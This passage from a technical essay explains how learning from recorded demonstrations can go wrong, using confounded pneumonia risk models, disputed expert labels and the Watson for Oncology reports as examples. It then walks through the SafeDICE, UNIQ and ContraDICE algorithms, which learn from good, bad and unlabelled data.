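Here $s$ is the severity and $a$ is the treatment. Half the patients are severe cases, so if everyone got the drug, $0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 22.5\%$ would die, compared with 30% if nobody got it. Among 200 patients, that is 45 deaths instead of 60. The calculation assumes that treated and untreated patients of the same severity are otherwise alike.

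An engineer might instead delete the patients who died and clone the treatment of the survivors, 67 of whom received the drug and 82 of whom did not. If the record omits severity, the resulting policy reduces useful care, giving the drug to 45% of patients where the doctors gave it to 50%. If the record includes severity, the policy is a small improvement, giving the drug to 83% of severe patients and 21% of mild ones, slightly more than the doctors did.

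Adjusting for a rough measure of severity may not be enough to reveal a drug's benefit. Suppose the record contains a score that correctly classifies 90% of patients as severe or mild, whether or not they received the drug. Among patients scored as severe, 39.1% of the treated and 37.7% of the untreated die. Among those scored as mild, the figures are 15.8% and 11.1%. The drug looks harmful in both groups because the misclassified patients hide its benefit. Doctors also notice signs that are never recorded, such as a patient's colour or confusion, so real adjustments are likely to be imperfect in the same way.

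Bovenzi and colleagues point out that patients may not be assigned to clinicians at random. If a hospital sends its hardest cases to its best doctors, labelling by outcome will mark those doctors' decisions as ones to avoid.

### How asthma came to look protective

Confounding of this kind nearly affected patient care in the 1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned human-readable rules, including that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

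Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Without hospital care, their risk of death would have been much higher.

The models estimated the risk of death under the care that patients had received. A hospital deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the risk without that care. The two risks may be similar for most patients, but they were very different for asthmatics. A hospital that relied on the prediction would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had made their risk look low.

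Testing the models for accuracy would not have exposed this, because the patients in the test data had received the same kind of care. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had a 0.86 probability of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use, because they knew how to correct the asthma error but could not see what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, whose asthma weight they could change.

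Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which described 14,199 patients by 46 features. Their model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. It learned the same asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana adds heart disease to the list and says the original network had probably learned these patterns without anyone noticing.

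The model had also learned from what doctors chose not to measure. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, meaning "not measured or assumed normal", and there were no recorded values between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Patients without a blood urea test had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors rarely order the test for people who seem well. A model that relies on such gaps depends on the judgement of the doctor it is supposed to advise.

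Caruana and colleagues could repair the model by deleting the asthma curve or by redrawing it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Deleting the curve is easy but incomplete, because the model would then ignore asthma when predicting a patient's risk. Redrawing it requires an estimate of how asthmatics would do without intensive care, and too few asthmatics in the data went without it to make that estimate.

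Behavioural cloning would have avoided this mistake, because doctors sent asthmatics to intensive care and a clone would have done the same. The danger came from using outcomes to decide who needed care. When a common treatment has a high death rate, copying the doctors is therefore a safer default than avoiding the treatment, unless there is good evidence from outside the records that it does harm.

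### Departures from a guideline

Guidelines provide that kind of outside evidence, because their recommendations often rest on clinical trials. A computer can also check whether the recorded treatment followed many of these recommendations. But a guideline describes a typical patient, and doctors have good reasons to depart from it for other patients.

In *Evidence-based cancer care* (2024), two reviewers compared the recommendations for 579 breast and bowel cancer patients at an Austrian hospital with German guidelines. They found full agreement in 78.2% of cases and major departures in 60 cases. The patient's preference accounted for 24 of the major departures, and other illnesses for nine. A labeller who marked every major departure as undesirable could therefore be wrong about as many as 33 of them, or 55%.

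Older patients are especially likely to have such reasons. *Impact of Age and Comorbidities On Therapeutic Decision-making Among Older Patients* (2025) covers 350 patients with cancers of the digestive system. Of these, 108 received treatment outside European guidelines, most often because of personal choice, their clinical situation or advanced kidney disease. A policy trained to avoid everything those doctors did could recommend standard treatment to people whose kidneys could not tolerate it.

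A hospital could instead use its own specialists' recommendations as the standard, but patients do not always follow those either. *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes* (2026) reviews 17 studies of breast cancer care, in which treatment matched the specialist meeting's recommendation in 17% to 93% of cases. The most common reason for a mismatch was that the patient wanted something else.

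In general practice, more of the departures from guidelines seem to be mistakes. Fürthauer, Flamm and Sönnichsen (2013), in *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines*, checked the treatment of 501 patients with conditions such as diabetes and heart failure at 58 Austrian practices. The treatment failed 205 of 1,224 guideline checks. When the researchers asked the doctors why, they found that in 126 of the 205 cases a doctor had wrongly believed that the patient did not need the drug. Labels based on the guidelines would have been right about most of these failures.

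Most of these errors were failures to prescribe, which leave no entry in the record. To mark them as undesirable, a labeller has to treat "no drug" as an action and know when the patient needed a drug. Even direct questions did not always establish the reason for a failure. Doctors blamed side effects for 22 of the failures, but patients reported side effects in only 11.

### Departures from what other doctors do

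Bovenzi and colleagues used the doctors themselves as the standard. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from recorded actions to the reward that would best explain them. They first estimated a reward from all the patients' records. They then scored each patient's treatment by how far the expected reward of the chosen actions, $r_{\text{sel}}$, fell below that of the best available actions, $r_{\text{opt}}$:

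$$C = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} e^{\,r_{\text{sel}}(t) - r_{\text{opt}}(t)}\right)^{1/n}$$

The main analysis discarded the lower-scoring half of the records and re-estimated the reward from the rest. The method does not penalise a doctor for a patient's death, which avoids the worst problem with outcome labels.

However, the score is an average over the whole hospital stay, so it can hide a single serious mistake. In a treatment with ten decisions, one terrible decision that loses 0.5 of reward gives the same score as ten trivial mistakes that lose 0.05 each. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) makes a related objection to ranking whole patient records. Most decisions occur when the patient is stable and any reasonable choice would do, so a useful label has to mark the few that determine whether the patient goes into shock.

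Comparing doctors with their colleagues is also circular, like basing a driving threshold on drivers' habits, so it misses any harmful practice that most doctors share. The unusual treatment it finds may only reflect a different style. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) warns that pooled records may mix several styles, with some doctors ordering more tests before they commit to a treatment or accepting more side effects for a stronger one. Its preliminary check found no detectable difference between groups of physicians in how the trained policy behaved, so it is unclear how much this mixing of styles matters.

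After discarding half the records, Bovenzi and colleagues found higher rewards for patients with low blood pressure. For patients with sepsis, the changes were uneven, with larger gains for Black patients than for white patients. This difference may be a sign of unequal care and is worth investigating. But their method inferred the rewards, so higher values do not mean that more patients would have survived.

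### Asking experts to judge

An expert can consider the patient's other illnesses and wishes, if they were recorded. But experts often disagree about difficult cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose treatments for written descriptions of complex sepsis cases. Without AI advice, they picked an optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). They chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 options.

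These cases were difficult by design, so the result does not mean that half of ordinary intensive-care decisions are poor. A choice can also score below the best one without being harmful. The study's scoring method is more useful for labelling than its headline figure. Five sepsis experts agreed on a quality score for every possible decision before the researchers recruited any participants, so they judged each option without knowing who would choose it.

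Reviewers of real records usually know what happened to the patient, and this affects their judgement. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave 191 Dutch doctors descriptions of emergency care with randomly chosen endings. For one patient with abdominal pain, 88% rated the care adequate when they read that the patient had done well, 84% when they read no ending, and 44% when they read that the patient had done badly. Knowing the outcome made no difference to ratings for a headache patient who had received excellent care, so the bias may be greatest where the quality of care is debatable.

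Supervisors of trainee doctors showed the same tendency in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025). They rated diagnostic decisions 5.25 out of 10 on average after a bad outcome and 6.26 after a good one, on a scale where 5 or below counted as insufficient. An expert who knows that the patient died may therefore reintroduce the bias that expert review was meant to remove.

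Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (2018), Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues had a Dutch hospital committee review the records of 50 deceased patients a second time, without access to its earlier verdicts. The committee reached the same verdict on whether care had caused harm in 41 cases, so $p_o = 0.82$. With $p_e = 0.5$, kappa is 0.64.

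The committee was much less consistent about whether the harm was preventable (kappa 0.32). When a different doctor examined the record the second time, kappa for preventability fell to 0.03, though this comparison began with only 19 records and is very uncertain. *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* (2016), conducted at a Canadian hospital, and *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* (2018) used larger samples. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, Çetin and Danış (2026) asked three specialists at a Turkish hospital whether patients had needed a urinary catheter.

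| What the reviewers judged | Cases in the study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused harm, Dutch hospital, different doctors | 19 | 0.66 |
| Whether that harm was preventable | Some of the 19 | 0.03 |
| Whether a bad outcome was an adverse event, Canadian hospital | 369 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| The same question after reviewers rated cases again | 369 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| Whether harm from a drug was preventable, emergency patients | 1,356 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
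| Whether a catheter was justified, Turkish hospital | 117 | 0.20 |

Kappa can be low when one answer is rare, so it exaggerates the disagreement about catheters. The specialists' agreement was 0.79 on a measure less affected by rare answers. Even so, a learning system would have very different numbers of examples to avoid depending on whose labels it was trained on. All three specialists used the same checklist and the same 117 records, with no information from after the emergency visit. One judged a single catheter inappropriate (0.9%), another ten (8.5%) and the third 30 (25.6%).

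Much of the gap came from one item on the checklist, bladder problems caused by nerve damage. One specialist accepted this as a reason for a catheter in 44 patients, and another accepted it in none. When Çetin and Danış replaced the more lenient specialist's answers on that item with the senior specialist's, the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank from 30-fold to sixfold. The specialists had not practised together or discussed what the items meant. A labelling project can do both cheaply. The Canadian figures suggest that going over cases again makes reviewers more consistent, although reviewers who agree can still be wrong.

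Experts are most useful when several of them apply definitions they agreed on beforehand, without seeing the outcome. Cases they still disagree on should go in neither the good set nor the bad set. In some projects, this would leave few undesirable examples. For example, all three specialists rejected only one of the 117 catheters and disagreed about 29 others.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, relied on experts more directly. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York specified how patients with particular characteristics should be treated. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, republished from a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, describes a training session in which three cancer specialists and five IBM engineers worked through bladder cancer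 cases. They decided which treatments the system should show in green as recommended, orange as alternatives or red as not recommended. The specialists had little evidence for some patients but still had to choose a colour.

The training used the doctors' preferences rather than patient survival. That avoided confounding by severity but made the system depend on a small group of doctors. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended the hospital's influence as "a very unapologetic bias", arguing that vast experience was the next best thing to randomised trials. This argument is reasonable for rare cancers, where a local doctor may have seen few cases, but weaker where hospitals have different drugs, patients or budgets. Doctors abroad complained that the advice favoured American practice.

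STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (July 2018) reported on two IBM presentations from summer 2017. According to the presentations, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on "synthetic" cases, which described invented patients. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM chose these numbers without statistical advice.

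In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug's most prominent safety warning is that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from testing and did not concern a real patient. The documents did not mention harm to any patient.

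STAT does not trace the error to a particular training case. It may have happened because the invented cases included too few patients with serious bleeding. Doctors who would never give bevacizumab to such a patient may not think to write a case that rules it out. Hospital records likewise contain few examples of a contraindication that everyone respects. A separate list of known contraindications would fill this gap better than more examples of ordinary care.

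IBM had started with historical patients in 2014, but Memorial Sloan Kettering said it used invented cases because treatment standards were changing too quickly for old records to reflect them. The hospital's lead trainer, Mark Kris, had earlier described how guidelines for metastatic lung cancer changed within a week of a conference presentation. A treatment that was correct when the doctor gave it can therefore be undesirable by the time a system learns from it, so labels need updating when the guidelines change.

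*Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) reports that IBM rejected the criticism as "not an accurate or timely representation". The company said that it had released 11 software updates in the past year, adding national guidelines for several cancers, and that 230 hospitals used its products, which had supported the care of 84,000 patients. In August 2018, after critical coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, IBM senior vice president John Kelly defended the work again, citing peer-reviewed research and feedback from doctors as evidence that Watson helped them make better decisions (Healthcare Innovation, *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories*, 2018).

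The presentations were a year old when STAT published them, so IBM may well have fixed some of the faults. IBM's usage figures count patients, including those served by its genomics products, so they do not show whether Watson for Oncology's advice was safe. Most of the published studies measured how often Watson agreed with doctors. Agreement ranged from about 33% in an unpublished Danish study to 96% for some cancers elsewhere. Measuring agreement cannot reveal mistakes that Watson and the doctors share, and according to one of IBM's presentations, the design of these studies made negative findings unlikely.

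Andrew Norden, the IBM deputy health chief who gave the presentations, proposed that IBM either train the system on more cases, with statisticians setting the minimum number, or start from standard guidelines and have Memorial Sloan Kettering mark where its practice differed. The second approach would have let doctors at other hospitals see which recommendations were one hospital's preference. STAT could not determine whether IBM adopted either proposal.

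## Training a policy to move away from bad demonstrations

Careful labelling is slow, so a project is likely to end up with a few labelled demonstrations and a large unreviewed log. The algorithms SafeDICE (2023), UNIQ (2024) and ContraDICE (2025) learn offline from this kind of data, using the bad demonstrations to identify which parts of the log a policy should not copy. Their developers tested them only on simulated robots, although some driving planners use a related idea.

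### A few labels and a large log

The algorithms draw on up to three datasets: a small good set of behaviour for the system to copy, a small bad set of behaviour for it to avoid, and a much larger unlabelled set that mixes both kinds in unknown proportions. ContraDICE uses all three, while SafeDICE and UNIQ work without the good set.

Bad demonstrations can be easier to collect than good ones. One violation is enough to mark a drive as bad, but a reviewer has to check the whole drive before calling it good. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE*, note that some bad examples already exist as separate collections, such as recordings from cars that crashed and chatbot messages that users reported as toxic. (A crash recording can also show a careful driver whom someone else hit, so even these collections need checking.)

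The unlabelled data matters because bad examples do not show what to do instead. Ten recordings of dangerous lane changes show little about how to follow a bend or stop at a light. In the UNIQ experiments, Hoang and colleagues also trained policies only to avoid bad demonstrations, with no unlabelled data. These policies performed inconsistently and did not learn the tasks properly.

### From a classifier to a density ratio

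All three algorithms require the density ratio $d^B(s,a)/d^U(s,a)$, where $d^B$ and $d^U$ are the visitation distributions of the bad and unlabelled data. The ratio measures how much more common a state-action pair is in the bad demonstrations than in the unlabelled log. Counting how often each pair occurs does not work, because the exact same combination of speed, position and steering angle almost never occurs twice.

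A classifier avoids the counting. An engineer trains a network to tell which dataset a pair of situation and action came from. Its output $c(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high for pairs that look like the bad data. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^B}[\log c(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{d^U}[\log(1-c(s,a))]$$

For any single pair, the quantity to maximise is $d^B\log c + d^U\log(1-c)$. Its slope is zero where $d^B/c = d^U/(1-c)$, which rearranges to

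$$\frac{d^B(s,a)}{d^U(s,a)} = \frac{c(s,a)}{1-c(s,a)}$$

Suppose that cutting in with a five-metre gap makes up 0.6% of the bad data and 0.1% of the log. A perfect classifier outputs $6/7 \approx 0.857$ for it, and $0.857/0.143$ gives the ratio of the two frequencies, 6, without the engineer having to define how small a gap is too small.

The conversion magnifies errors when the classifier is very confident. An output of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9, 0.99 gives 99, and 0.999 gives 999. A network with only ten bad recordings to learn from can memorise them and become too confident. Jang and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising sharp changes in the classifier's output between similar inputs during training.

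### SafeDICE: subtracting the bad behaviour

An obvious way to use the bad set is to make the policy as different from it as possible. A common measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(d \,\|\, d^B) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\log\frac{d(s,a)}{d^B(s,a)}$$

The divergence between the policy's distribution of actions and the bad drivers' is zero when the two match and has no upper limit, which makes it a poor target for maximisation. If none of the bad drivers steered into a ditch, a policy that does so is infinitely far from them by this measure. Jang and colleagues call this kind of training "very unstable".

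They instead estimate the good behaviour and train the policy to copy it. If a share $\eta$ of the log comes from bad demonstrators and the rest from good ones, then $d^U = (1-\eta)\,d^G + \eta\,d^B$. Solving for the good behaviour gives

$$d^G = \frac{d^U - \eta\,d^B}{1-\eta}$$

In an invented example, a driver behind a slow lorry can wait, change lanes safely or change lanes unsafely. Good drivers do these things 60%, 38% and 2% of the time, and bad drivers 10%, 20% and 70%. Bad drivers produced a fifth of the log, so it contains 50% waiting, 34.4% safe changes and 15.6% unsafe ones. Nobody knows the true value of this share, $\eta$, and the answer depends heavily on the guess.

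| Assumed share of bad driving | Wait | Safe change | Unsafe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain cloning of the log) | 50.0% | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| 0.1 | 54.4% | 36.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.2 (the true share) | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.223 (the SafeDICE rule) | 61.5% | 38.5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 67.1% | 40.6% | −7.7%, which is impossible |

SafeDICE uses the largest share that leaves no negative probabilities, which is the smallest value of $d^U/d^B$ anywhere in the data. In the example this is $0.156/0.70 \approx 0.223$. Jang and colleagues show that the error is small if good demonstrators almost never do what is most typical of the bad ones. The rule removes slightly too much, which is safer than removing too little when the action is dangerous.

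But the rule depends on a single pair in the log, the one with the highest classifier output. If an overconfident classifier outputs 0.99 for one pair, the estimated share is $1/0.99 - 1 \approx 0.01$. SafeDICE would then subtract almost nothing, and the policy in the example would still change lanes unsafely 15% of the time.

Each decision in a real drive affects the next. SafeDICE therefore requires the policy to visit each situation as often as its earlier actions lead there. For example, a policy cannot spend time in a safe gap without having driven into it. To meet this requirement, the algorithm trains a second network that passes information backwards through the log, so an action that tends to lead to trouble later also gets less weight. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions according to their weights.

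Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on three simulated machines from a standard suite. A run's total penalty is the sum of the penalties from its steps, such as a penalty for moving a joint too fast.

| Machine | Average cost, cloning the log | Average cost, SafeDICE | Runs over the limit, cloning | Runs over the limit, SafeDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 152 | 69 | 22% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot | 178 | 148 | 38% | 24% |
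| Pole balanced on a cart | 184 | 155 | 48% | 34% |

The walker result is impressive because only ten bad runs had labels, while the log held 2,000 runs. On the other two machines, SafeDICE removed only about a third of the violations. An algorithm that received the true reward and cost of every step did much better on the cart, breaking the limit in 6% of its runs.

SafeDICE lost almost no task performance on these machines, but acting safely there meant losing little reward. The safe and unsafe walkers that produced the data had nearly identical average returns (total reward per run), of 939.7 and 940.1. In another task, where a robot presses buttons among hazards, the safe demonstrators' returns averaged 8.3 and the unsafe ones' averaged 21.9. SafeDICE was safer than cloning there too, but its return fell.

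Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. Hoang and colleagues ran SafeDICE for their UNIQ experiments in 12 settings where simulated robots move among hazards, and on average it exceeded the safety limit in every one.

### UNIQ: maximising the distance

Hoang and colleagues object that SafeDICE still imitates a mixture built from the log, which may not be worth imitating. UNIQ returns to the idea of getting far away from the bad data but keeps the distance under control. It looks for a reward $r$ and a policy $\pi$ that together minimise

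$$\mathbb{E}_{d^B}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r(s,a)] - H(\pi) + \psi(r)$$

The first two terms favour a reward that is low for the bad demonstrators' behaviour and high for the policy's. The entropy $H(\pi)$ favours policies that spread probability over several actions, and the penalty $\psi(r)$ is meant to stop the rewards from growing without limit.

Many imitation methods adjust the reward to expose differences between the learner and an expert, then adjust the policy to remove them. UNIQ adjusts both the reward and the policy to widen the learner's difference from the bad demonstrators, so the two adjustments no longer work against each other. However, the final training problem is not convex, so training may not find the best solution.

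The bad set is too small to estimate the first term well, so UNIQ estimates it from the log, weighting each record by the density ratio so that records resembling the bad demonstrations count most. It trains a network $Q(s,a)$ that scores each action by its immediate reward and the rewards likely to follow. It then trains the policy to imitate the log, giving more weight to actions that score well for their situation.

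Hoang and colleagues' main tests include the button task, which they call Point-Button. The robot incurs costs when it enters a hazard zone or touches an obstacle, and a run counts as bad if its total exceeds 25. Every version of the log held 1,600 runs from an unsafe policy, plus a varying number from a safe one. (The main text can be read as giving Point-Button-1 the fewest safe runs. The appendix lists safe-to-unsafe ratios of 1:1, 1:4 and 1:16 in order of difficulty, so Point-Button-1 has the most.)

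| Setting | Safe runs in the log | Cost: cloning | Cost: SafeDICE | Cost: UNIQ | Return: cloning | Return: UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button-1 | 1,600 | 92.9 | 66.5 | 12.2 | 25.9 | 8.8 |
| Point-Button-2 | 400 | 118.7 | 114.6 | 19.1 | 29.2 | 10.3 |
| Point-Button-3 | 100 | 130.9 | 128.6 | 55.5 | 30.6 | 14.9 |

UNIQ cut the cost by 87% in the easiest setting, but the return fell by 66%. SafeDICE barely improved on cloning in the harder settings. This would happen if it greatly underestimated the share of bad demonstrations, but the tests do not establish whether that was the cause.

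In practice, UNIQ's result depended on the quality of the log, although Hoang and colleagues say that in theory it does not. With 100 safe runs, the average cost was more than twice the limit. UNIQ's final step copies actions from the log, and 94% of the runs in that log came from the unsafe policy.

### How much of the safety comes from doing less

A robot that presses fewer buttons also passes fewer hazards. A policy cloned from the safe runs alone earned 16.4 on Point-Button, nearly twice as much as UNIQ in the easiest setting. Hoang and colleagues' view that avoiding the bad actions leaves no high-return options therefore cannot be the whole explanation for UNIQ's low returns.

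Cost divided by return roughly measures the danger per unit of useful work. The next table compares UNIQ, in the setting with the most safe data, to cloning only the safe runs.

| Task | Safe runs only: return | Safe runs only: cost | Cost per unit of return | UNIQ: return | UNIQ: cost | Cost per unit of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 25.9 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 20.7 | 23.5 | 1.1 |
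| Car-Goal | 26.2 | 23.6 | 0.9 | 21.0 | 15.4 | 0.7 |
| Point-Button | 16.4 | 29.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 1.4 |
| Car-Button | 4.4 | 56.7 | 12.9 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 15.6 |

UNIQ had a lower total cost than perfect deletion of the bad demonstrations on all four tasks, but a lower cost per unit of return on only two. On this evidence, pushing away from bad demonstrations has no consistent advantage over perfectly deleting them. But perfect deletion requires identifying every safe run in the log, while UNIQ needs labels for only some of the bad ones. UNIQ was clearly the safest of the methods given the same information. SafeDICE's cost per unit of return was 2.9 on the easiest Point-Button setting.

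A policy with a low average cost can also have some high-cost runs. In the easiest Point-Button setting, UNIQ's average cost was about half the limit, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 61.5, well over twice the limit. In the easiest Point-Goal setting, its worst tenth averaged 101.0, close to plain cloning's 106.3. Even the safe demonstrators on Point-Button had a mean cost of 24.4, just below the limit, with a standard deviation of 34.1, so many of their runs must have exceeded it.

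UNIQ did far better when the rule was a speed limit. For Cheetah, a simulated running robot, it needed only one bad run to bring the average cost down to zero, while SafeDICE's average cost with the same data was 576. UNIQ's return was 2,755, close to the safe demonstrators' 2,751 and 9% below the unsafe ones' 3,027. Speeding is probably easier to learn to avoid because it is visible at each moment, whereas a robot near a hazard makes many of the same movements in safe and unsafe runs.

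Researchers are still studying how to avoid bad behaviour without any expert data. *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) also treats this as a cooperative problem and uses unlabelled data to support training.

### ContraDICE: towards the good and away from the bad

A small good set can stop a policy from fleeing into behaviour that is merely different. Hoang and colleagues designed ContraDICE to use good and bad examples together. It minimises

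$$f(d) = D_{KL}(d \,\|\, d^G) - \alpha\, D_{KL}(d \,\|\, d^B)$$

where $d$ is the policy's visitation distribution. The first term pulls the policy towards the good demonstrations, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones. The designer sets the strength of the push, $\alpha$.

Subtracting a divergence could bring back the instability that Jang and colleagues warned about. It does not if $\alpha$ is at most 1, as two lines of algebra show:

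$$f(d) = \sum d\log d - \sum d\log d^G - \alpha\sum d\log d + \alpha\sum d\log d^B$$

$$= (1-\alpha)\sum d\log d + \sum d\,(\alpha\log d^B - \log d^G)$$

The function $d\log d$ is convex (it curves upwards), and it stays convex when multiplied by a nonnegative number. The last sum is linear in $d$, so it adds no curvature. Therefore $f$ is convex for $\alpha \le 1$, and any minimum that training finds is global. (The appendix to the ContraDICE paper leaves the logarithms out of the linear term, but the conclusion is correct.) This guarantee applies to the ideal problem, in which training can adjust $d$ directly, but not when neural networks approximate the solution.

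### The lane change under ContraDICE

For a single decision, minimising $f$ has an exact solution. The probability of each action is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{d^G}{(d^B)^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is the good probability squared, divided by the bad probability. For the drivers behind the lorry, it gives the following policy.

| | Wait | Safe change | Unsafe change |
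|---|---|---|---|
| Good drivers | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Bad drivers | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Good² / bad | 3.6 | 0.722 | 0.00057 |
| Resulting policy | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.0001 |

The policy makes the unsafe lane change about 150 times less often than the good drivers do. A fleet that faced this decision a million times a day would still change lanes unsafely about 130 times a day, so strictly prohibiting the change requires a separate filter.

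The policy also makes less than half as many safe lane changes as the good drivers. Nothing is wrong with these changes, and a car that waits too often may miss its exit. The bad drivers changed lanes safely twice as often as they waited, so the formula slightly lowers the probability of a safe change relative to waiting. Squaring also exaggerates any preference the good drivers already had. Even if the bad drivers had waited and changed lanes safely equally often, the policy would wait about 71% of the time.

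A stronger push makes the policy more cautious.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Wait | Safe change | Unsafe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 30.0% | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0.013% |
| 0.75 | 98.0% | 2.0% | Less than one in 100 million |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At $\alpha = 1$ the curved term disappears, and the policy always takes the action with the highest ratio of good to bad. Hoang and colleagues tried values of 1 and above with a modified version of the algorithm, which generally performed poorly.

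The formula can also favour an action just because it is missing from the bad set. Suppose that good drivers brake to a halt behind the lorry 1% of the time, and make safe lane changes 1 percentage point less often, while bad drivers brake to a halt once in 10,000 decisions. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the policy would brake to a halt 19% of the time. If the bad set holds only ten drives, a harmless but unusual action may be missing by chance. The formula would also strongly favour stopping on a fast road for no reason if that were missing.

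### The training steps

The exact solution is impossible to apply directly to a long drive because it requires the probability of every possible situation. ContraDICE approximates it in four steps.

1. It trains one classifier to separate the good data from the unlabelled log and another to separate the bad data from the log. Call their outputs $c^G$ and $c^B$.
2. It gives every record in the log a score, $\Psi = \log\frac{c^G}{1-c^G} - \alpha\log\frac{c^B}{1-c^B}$, which is high for behaviour that is common in the good set and rare in the bad one.
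3. It trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to combine the score of an action with the scores of what is likely to follow. A second network, $V(s)$, estimates the value of each situation.
4. It clones the log with each record weighted by $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$, where a larger $\beta$ makes the weights more equal.

The exact version of the third step contains an exponential that can grow large enough to make training fail. Hoang and colleagues replace it with a linear lower bound, which is accurate only in a special case but much more stable. They also tried capping the exponential, which prevented numerical failures but lowered performance, and on some tasks the policy did not learn.

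In the detailed pseudocode, the classifiers judge the situation an action led to instead of the action itself. This may suit a simulated robot better than a car, because in a driving log with ten frames a second, a safe steering movement and a dangerous one lead to almost the same situation a tenth of a second later.

Because of the fourth step, even ContraDICE learns by copying. Every weight is positive, so no record directly pushes an action's probability down. The unsafe action becomes rare because other actions get much larger weights. In the lorry example, the exact weights are 7.2 for each recorded wait, 2.1 for each safe change and 0.0037 for each unsafe one. Unlike the fixed discounts discussed earlier, these weights come from the data and apply to bad behaviour that no reviewer has found.

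Weighting does not add missing examples. In the earlier case of dense traffic, the log had 150 unsafe lane changes and only 10 safe ones. With these weights, the unsafe changes would together count for about half a record and the safe ones for 21 records, but the policy would still have only ten examples of how to change lanes safely there. The bad data can still help $Q$ lower the weight of earlier actions that took the car into traffic it could not handle.

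### Results on 18 datasets

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 combinations of data from simulated walking robots, robot hands and a robot arm in a kitchen. Each good set contained one expert run, and each bad set contained 10 or 25 runs. The score is 0 for random behaviour and 100 for a reference expert, so a policy that outperforms the expert scores above 100.

| Method | Data used | Average score |
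|---|---|---|
| Cloning the good run | Good | 2.9 |
| Cloning the log | Unlabelled | 26.4 |
| SafeDICE | Bad and unlabelled | 19.5 |
| ContraDICE without the bad set | Good and unlabelled | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE | All three | 94.1 |

Comparing scores with SafeDICE is unfair because it cannot use the expert run. The fairest measure of what bad data adds is the rise from 78.8 to 94.1. Five of the 18 datasets account for about two thirds of this gain. The score rose most, from 34.5 to 92.1, on a task in which a robot hand moves a ball to a target. On a door-opening task it rose only from 104.7 to 105.0, because the policy already matched the expert without the bad data.

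Bad examples helped most when good ones were scarce. With one expert run, ten bad runs were enough for ContraDICE to reach its best performance. Without bad runs, it needed three to five expert runs. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad runs help about as much as one good run. This benefit is modest for a company that can pay trained drivers to record more good driving.

On the walking tasks, a rival method called ILID could outperform ContraDICE trained without bad data when both had larger sets of good demonstrations. ILID discards records that do not connect to good behaviour. ContraDICE keeps the whole log, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that its final step may give large weights to poor records.

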